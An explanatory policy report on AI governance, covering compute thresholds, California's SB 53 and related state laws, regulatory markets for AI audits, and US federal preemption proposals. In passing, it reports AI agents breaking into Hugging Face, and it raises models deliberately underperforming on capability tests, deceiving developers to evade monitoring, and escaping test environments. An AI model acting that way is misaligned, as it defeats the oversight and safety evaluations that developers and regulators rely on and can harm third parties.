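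Errors in estimating training compute can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but an estimate based on benchmarks gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is above the American threshold. Regulators can ask the company, but they need a reason to, and it is hard for outsiders to catch a company that miscounts in its own favour.

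Two forecasts from 2025 show how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds could grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast a count of all models released by the end of 2028.

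| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, so 165 models would mean between four and five each. The workload could be smaller because, as Kumar and Manning note, some of the models may be available only in China, and the Act may not cover image and video models. It could be larger if companies that modify somebody else's model also have to comply.

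The largest known training run has grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold growth per year. Epoch estimated Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and in July 2026 the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. If the trend had held, the largest run would have been roughly ten times the size of Grok-3 by then. Companies may have kept bigger runs secret, and they have also used compute in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy use of compute for experiments to find better training methods, and adds that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

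### The same capability for less compute

Those experiments make the threshold out of date in the opposite direction. With better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods, a developer can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. If the gain is g-fold a year, then

compute needed after t years = original compute / g^t

A common rough estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later. That is below both the EU and American thresholds.

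| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time until the model needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together with the threefold gain, this would cut the cost of the $70 million run to about $1 million in three years. The threshold was supposed to exempt small companies because they could not afford to build dangerous models, but by this estimate many soon could.

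These figures are averages and may not hold for every ability. For example, some techniques work better on larger models. But the general direction is not in dispute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports rules based on compute but warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many of them.

Regulators who want to update the threshold therefore have to choose between lowering it to keep covering the same capabilities, which would bring in more and more small developers, and raising it to keep the number of models manageable, which would let more capable models go unregulated. The Commission can change the EU threshold but would face the same choice. Heim and Koessler criticise the Act's instruction to take "increased hardware efficiency" into account. Cheaper chips allow more companies to reach 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what a model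 trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

Heim and Koessler add that a regulator need not lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. By the time a small firm can build what only the largest companies could build three years earlier, banks and hospitals may have had time to strengthen their defences. How much this extra time helps depends on the danger, since protecting a population against a new pathogen takes much longer than repairing a software weakness that a model finds.

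### Distillation and inference compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a 30-billion-parameter student.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 2.7 × 10^24 |
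| Writing the teacher's tokens | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The second row uses two operations per parameter because the teacher only makes predictions. A recital to the AI Act says that generating synthetic data counts towards the total, but the student's total is still only about a third of the EU threshold. The recital does not mention the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act might cover such a student anyway, because compute is not its only criterion.

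Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the first large training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar figure but treats it as a loophole, since a small amount of compute can change a model a lot. The case for leaving out later training has also weakened since 2024 because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of improvements now comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

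One of those techniques, letting a trained model compute for longer while it answers, adds nothing to training compute. The model can use the extra inference compute to work through intermediate steps or to try several solutions and choose the best. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Hooker cites an estimate that such improvements are equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then perform like one trained with between 1.8 × 10^26 and 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold, although its official compute count would not change. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below even the EU threshold, yet they solve harder mathematics problems than GPT-4, which is above it.

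This effect has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute, because its performance would stop improving long before that. But the paper still describes inference as a big challenge to compute thresholds.

Adding inference to the count would cause new problems. Training happens once, so a developer can report a single number for it, but inference compute depends on how each person uses the model. The same model might answer one person in a second and work all night for another. A law that counted inference would have to regulate how people use the model as well as the model itself. The developer also could not know the total before release, and compute was chosen mainly because it could be known by then.

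### Is a crude filter good enough?

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* mentions that she headed Cohere For AI, the company's research arm, at the time. Cohere develops language models, including two of the small models she praises for beating larger ones, Command R and Aya 23.

Her evidence is mixed. She shows that the best average score of small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But many of her comparisons are between models with different numbers of parameters, and the formula also depends on the number of training tokens. BLOOM, one of her examples of a large model with poor results, has 176 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the 7.2 × 10^23 that Epoch reports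 for Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model. BLOOM's poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether compute matters.

Another of her examples supports her argument better. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about five times the compute used to train Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they argue that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only be a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of each model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. The executive order mostly required reports, and the AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. EU law uses a similar filter for online platforms, where reaching 45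 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment.

They would also keep most AI rules independent of compute. Hooker is right that small models can produce toxic text or reveal private data, but a legislature can address those harms with rules that cover every model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that courts and regulators might treat compute as evidence of risk under existing law, even where no statute sets a threshold.

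Using thresholds as a first filter answers the complaint that they cover harmless models, since a developer can drop the extra precautions once its model passes the later tests. It does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to test them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after training would not let models "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones, and they suggested a safety margin of about tenfold. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would use up that margin in a little over two years, even without gains from inference.

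How serious this is depends on what lawmakers want the threshold for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. If that remains true, a threshold near the top gives governments early warning of a new capability. It does much less to control the capability once smaller and cheaper models have it too. A government that wants both early warning and later control would need other rules as well, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, which can work whatever model the customer used.

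### What could replace a fixed number

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed number | Changes without a new decision | Somebody must choose what it follows |
| Rank among current models | Covers a fairly steady number of models | Danger may not depend on rank |
| Capability tests | Closest to the actual risk | Available only once a model exists |
| Size of the company | Training methods don't affect it | Can miss small or new developers |

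Governments already index many legal amounts. Hooker mentions an American limit in consumer credit law that rises each year with prices. Consumer prices have an official index, but an AI threshold could follow at least two trends. If the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations had risen fivefold a year with the size of leading training runs, it would have reached 1.25 × 10^28 three years later, about 25 times more than the largest run Epoch knows of. If it had instead been cut to a third each year to match gains in efficiency, it would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24. The results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so the choice of index would matter far more than the starting number.

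A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises as training runs grow, so lawmakers don't need a forecast to set it. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch's estimates, that would include GPT-4.5 but exclude GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

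Hooker prefers selecting the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the particular risks that worry a government. Regulators would have a predictable workload and could build experience. But a developer could not be sure whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors released. And if the best hundred models could all help somebody build a weapon, a rule for the top ten would exempt the other ninety.

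Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure each model against a fixed danger. Heim and Koessler reject them as a first filter, mainly because they are expensive and come too late to influence how a company trains a model. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result, and failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Companies might design models to do badly on the official test, or a model might deliberately underperform. A test also loses its value once the leading models score close to 100%, as OpenAI reports for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4. Capability tests make more sense as a second stage, for models that a simpler rule has already selected.

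"Effective compute" is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. Developers could then not stay below the threshold just by becoming more efficient. But researchers disagree about which performance to measure, and the calculation requires details that companies keep secret. Heim and Koessler think it is useful inside companies but advise regulators against using it for now.

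The remaining option is to regulate companies according to their revenue or research spending, and to apply the duties to all their advanced AI work. Distilling a model or letting it compute for longer does not change either figure. Research spending also includes the experiments that make later models more efficient, which a compute count for a single model leaves out. Duties on the company could cover systems that it uses internally and never releases.

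Money is still an indirect measure of danger. A retailer with large revenues may use AI only to predict sales, so a revenue threshold would also have to be limited to companies that develop advanced models. A well-funded start-up may have no revenue when it trains its first one. A threshold based on research spending would cover that start-up, but lawmakers would have to define which research counts, and companies could move work to partners or subsidiaries unless the law added their budgets together. Inflation and the industry's growth would gradually make any fixed amount outdated, though probably much more slowly than better algorithms make compute thresholds outdated.

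California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Because a company must meet both conditions, small firms are exempt from these duties, but so is a very large company that builds equally capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

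## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) explains that developers would have had to run safety tests on these models and keep the ability to shut down the ones they controlled. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system, and Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

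SB 1047 would have left developers some freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that they would mostly have had to have a safety policy, tell the state what was in it and follow it. The later laws kept that idea.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing the simplest tasks, whether or not anyone relied on it for critical decisions.

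Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to danger, as distilled models show. But that is a reason to add rules for small models, not to leave large ones without any. Acting on his complaint about use would repeat the approach of the EU's 2021 proposal, which sorted systems by intended use and so overlooked general-purpose models. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, in a setting that no legislator would list as high-risk.

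Newsom also wrote that adaptability was critical and that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but he named no mechanism for keeping them current. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their working group published its final report in June 2025. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations through a light-touch approach that relies on transparency.

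The act's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), give the reasoning. Companies study the effects of their own models, so the public would benefit from seeing more of what the companies know. Whistleblowers can reveal what companies leave out, and incident reports can show harms that appear only after release. The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little for outsiders to rely on.

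This approach gives the state better evidence for any stricter rules it may want later, but it mainly helps people notice problems sooner.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The act is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

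- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer above the act's $500 million revenue limit must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

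All developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the capabilities the company treats as dangerous. But legislators set no standard for what a company writes on each topic. According to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

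Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3%.

The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that it had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in this way.

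SB 53 also does not resolve Newsom's objection about size, since it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law.

### Who can change the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The act does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

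According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the department can only recommend updates, and only the Legislature can adopt them. Changing the 10^26 figure therefore takes five steps.

1. The department reviews the evidence and reports to the Legislature.
2. A member introduces a bill.
3. Both houses pass it.
4. The governor signs it.
5. The new definition takes effect, normally on the following 1 January.

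Suppose that in February 2027, just after the first review, a company releases a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The department recommends a lower threshold by 1 January 2028, the governor signs a bill in September 2028, and the new threshold applies from 1 January 2029, 23 months after the model's release.

Legislators could act sooner by starting without the department or by adding an urgency clause, which lets a law take effect immediately. They could also ignore the department's advice. In the EU, the Commission could classify the model individually without waiting for a new threshold.

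The act also limits what the department is likely to recommend, because the department has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, whether the definition is simple and whether outsiders could check it. All three favour compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do. The yearly review may keep the threshold up to date, but it is unlikely to replace compute with a better measure of danger.

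### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
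| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Yearly independent audits | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's requirement for developers to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028, while its whistleblower rules start in 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay gives developers time to fit the new duties into the programmes they may need for California and New York.

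Illinois developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The ordinary deadline is a fifth as long as California's.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes what the Illinois audits will involve. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

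Illinois's audits begin almost eighteen months after the governor signed the act. The delay matters less for an audit than it would for a compute threshold, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises no matter how capable its models have become.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. If so, one state can raise that standard on its own. California's legislators removed a yearly audit requirement from an early version of SB 53, but Illinois will require one of many of the same companies from 2028, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

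### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a way to update the technical rules without going back to the legislature. They argue that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly. But if governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, they say, private organisations will decide questions of value that elected governments ought to decide, such as how much safety to give up for efficiency.

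Their solution is to create a market in regulation.

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private organisations apply for licences as regulators by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete with one another and develop new methods as the technology changes.
5. The government audits the regulators, which keep their licences only if they achieve the outcome.

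A private regulator for banks, for example, could build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. If criminals found a way to fool those systems, the regulator could change its software within days, and the legal limit on fraud would stay the same. Legislators would need to act only if the limit was wrong or did not cover a new harm.

Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. They don't claim it would work in all circumstances. Clark is not a neutral advocate, because his employer would be one of the companies choosing a regulator.

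### How much of the idea California adopted

The 2025 version of SB 813 was close to a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from any that no longer met the organisations' requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification.

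Legislators then replaced the Attorney General's role with a state commission. In the July 2026 version, the commission had seven members and would have written safety standards itself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised this version for keeping technical requirements out of the statute, where they might become obsolete before they took effect. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade group, warned that companies would face conflicting standards in different states.

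The final version, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, includes neither the commission nor the presumption of reasonable care. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", a body with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

| Element of a regulatory market | SB 813 as signed |
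|---|---|
| Government sets outcomes for AI systems | No, only criteria for the verifiers |
| Government licenses private bodies | Partly, by designating qualified verifiers |
| Private bodies devise and update the methods | Yes |
| Companies must use one of these bodies | No |
| Government can remove a body that performs badly | Yes, once the agency has written the procedure |

Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods and, once designated, report on them every year to the agency and the Legislature. The agency must also revise its criteria as technology changes, and it can do so without a new bill. California therefore adopted the part of the idea that makes rules easier to update, but not the part that would make companies follow them. If an AI system causes harm, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

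AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before they can audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. But the committee's analysis said that, as of July 2026, California had not enacted any law requiring an independent AI audit. Unless that changes, registered auditors will have little compulsory work. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that more rules were likely to follow and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

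An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened the registry in 2027. With the later date, Illinois will require audits a year before California starts registering auditors. Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but California trade groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards. If they are right, the first auditors will have to work out what a proper audit involves as they go, much as companies in Europe prepared for the AI Act without its technical standards.

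### Turning a company's policy into law

A company's own framework is the easiest of SB 53's rules to update. The company must review it at least once a year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No legislator or official has to approve the change.

This also means the law is only as strong as the company policy it enforces. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that can plan a serious cyberattack without help, and its next model can. The company could rewrite the framework to allow release with extra monitoring, publish a justification and release the model. The Attorney General could sue if the company lied about the risk or broke the new version, but not just because the new version was weaker.

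The penalty for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to promise less. A company that promises six weeks of testing by outside experts and stops after four has clearly broken that promise, while a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break. Publication partly counters this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare policies and criticise vague ones.

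Illinois's audits will not solve the problem, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own policy. A company with a weak policy could follow it fully and receive a good report.

One remedy is for the evaluator to judge the danger as well. The committee's analysis summarises a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which an independent evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. SB 813's verifiers will have the expertise for this work, but they can do it only if a developer invites them.

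Legislators could also set minimum requirements themselves, such as compulsory tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but they would need to let an agency replace outdated tests. Hadfield and Clark's approach avoids naming a test, but it needs an outcome that the government can measure.

### Auditors paid by developers

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor known for harsh findings may lose clients to a more lenient one. Hadfield and Clark's first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), addresses this by requiring each private regulator to achieve the government's outcome to get and keep its licence, so private regulators would not compete on how well they protect the public.

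That works for fraud, which is common enough to count. It works badly for catastrophes. Imagine that a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance. Over five years, the chance of a clean record is

- 0.98^5, or about 90%, for the lenient regulator
- 0.998^5, or about 99%, for the strict one.

In about nine cases out of ten, the two regulators would have identical records and the government would renew both licences, even though one allowed ten times the risk of the other. The government could instead judge the regulators on more frequent events, such as escapes from a test environment that cause no injury, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would leave many of these out of the state's data.

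California's laws deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, a developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so they can accept one as soon as the audit ends.

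None of these rules removes auditors' fear of losing next year's contract. Auditors may also depend on a developer for more than their fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few independent organisations could easily have paid for that much computing themselves, though the free credits do not show that METR's findings were biased.

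Anthropic's proposal includes government funding for evaluators, or a common fund that would pay them so that none depended on a single developer. But if developers could still choose their evaluator, lenient evaluators would get more work. The state could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself, though it would need staff who could judge their competence.

Publishing more of the results would also help. Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer, except for confidential information. In Illinois, the developer publishes only a high-level summary of the audit. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have a government centre license the verifiers, review their results and suspend those that broke the rules. Officials who saw every report could notice if one auditor consistently found fewer problems than the others. Illinois officials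 will also have access to the full reports, but they could need several years to see a pattern because only a few companies will be audited each year.

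## Proposals to bar US states from regulating AI, and the case for waiting

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Federal law can displace state law, a power called preemption, and since 2025 members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to preempt state rules on AI. Many supporters want one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Others think it is too early for detailed rules of any kind. They accept that law lags behind AI but doubt that the lag does much harm.

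### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The first and broadest proposal was a clause that the House of Representatives put into a 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years, suspending existing laws as well as blocking new ones. The clause included no federal safety duties to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

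That November, Trump asked Republicans to try again by adding the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen's objection that the ban would strip away state protections "without putting any federal guardrails in place". The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

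On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the order instead created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

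Political pressure may have achieved more than these legal theories. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia was "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

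| Proposal | Limit on the states | Duration | Federal duties in return | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement of AI laws | 10 years | None | Senate removed the clause |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | No end date | None | Courts have not settled the question |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | No laws on how companies develop models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
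| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date | Similar duties, plus federal minimum standards and emergency orders | In committee |
| Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Full text not released | As in July, with more incident reporting | Republican co-author has not agreed |

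The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have received $100 million a year, up from $15 million now, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

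Critics doubted that courts could separate developing a model from using it. For example, a state law on how chatbots talk to children regulates use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would exploit the clause in court to get other state laws struck down. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued that fifty different laws could make the United States fall behind China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

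After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, now supports the bill. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws.

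### What the FRONTIER Act would require, and who could change it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers. The revenue and spending limits apply to totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
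| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also pay a licensed organisation for continuing assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act would fix several weaknesses of the state laws. Under California's SB 53, a company can weaken its own framework if it publishes its reasons. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Under Secretary would also have to withdraw an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

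The quickest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement and, in the most urgent cases, without warning the company first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Once somebody noticed the danger, the government could decide in days rather than years.

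The compute threshold is much harder to correct. The Under Secretary could raise it by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to take improvements in algorithms into account, and those are a reason to lower the threshold.

The July bill could also have stopped states from addressing catastrophic risks from models below its threshold. Its federal duties apply to frontier models, but its ban on state rules covers disclosures about catastrophic risk from any "AI model". If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, the federal duties would not apply, and a state that required the company to disclose the risk or pay for an audit would probably break the federal ban. States would still have their general laws, such as fraud and negligence law.

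The word "new" also makes the bill's scope uncertain. The bill bans state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a court would have to decide whether the ban covers them.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the ban with floor preemption, which sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. A state could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. For instance, Illinois's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would remain in force even if the federal deadline were longer. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because one state might have a short reporting deadline and weak audits while another had the reverse. The full text will need to specify whether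 courts compare laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

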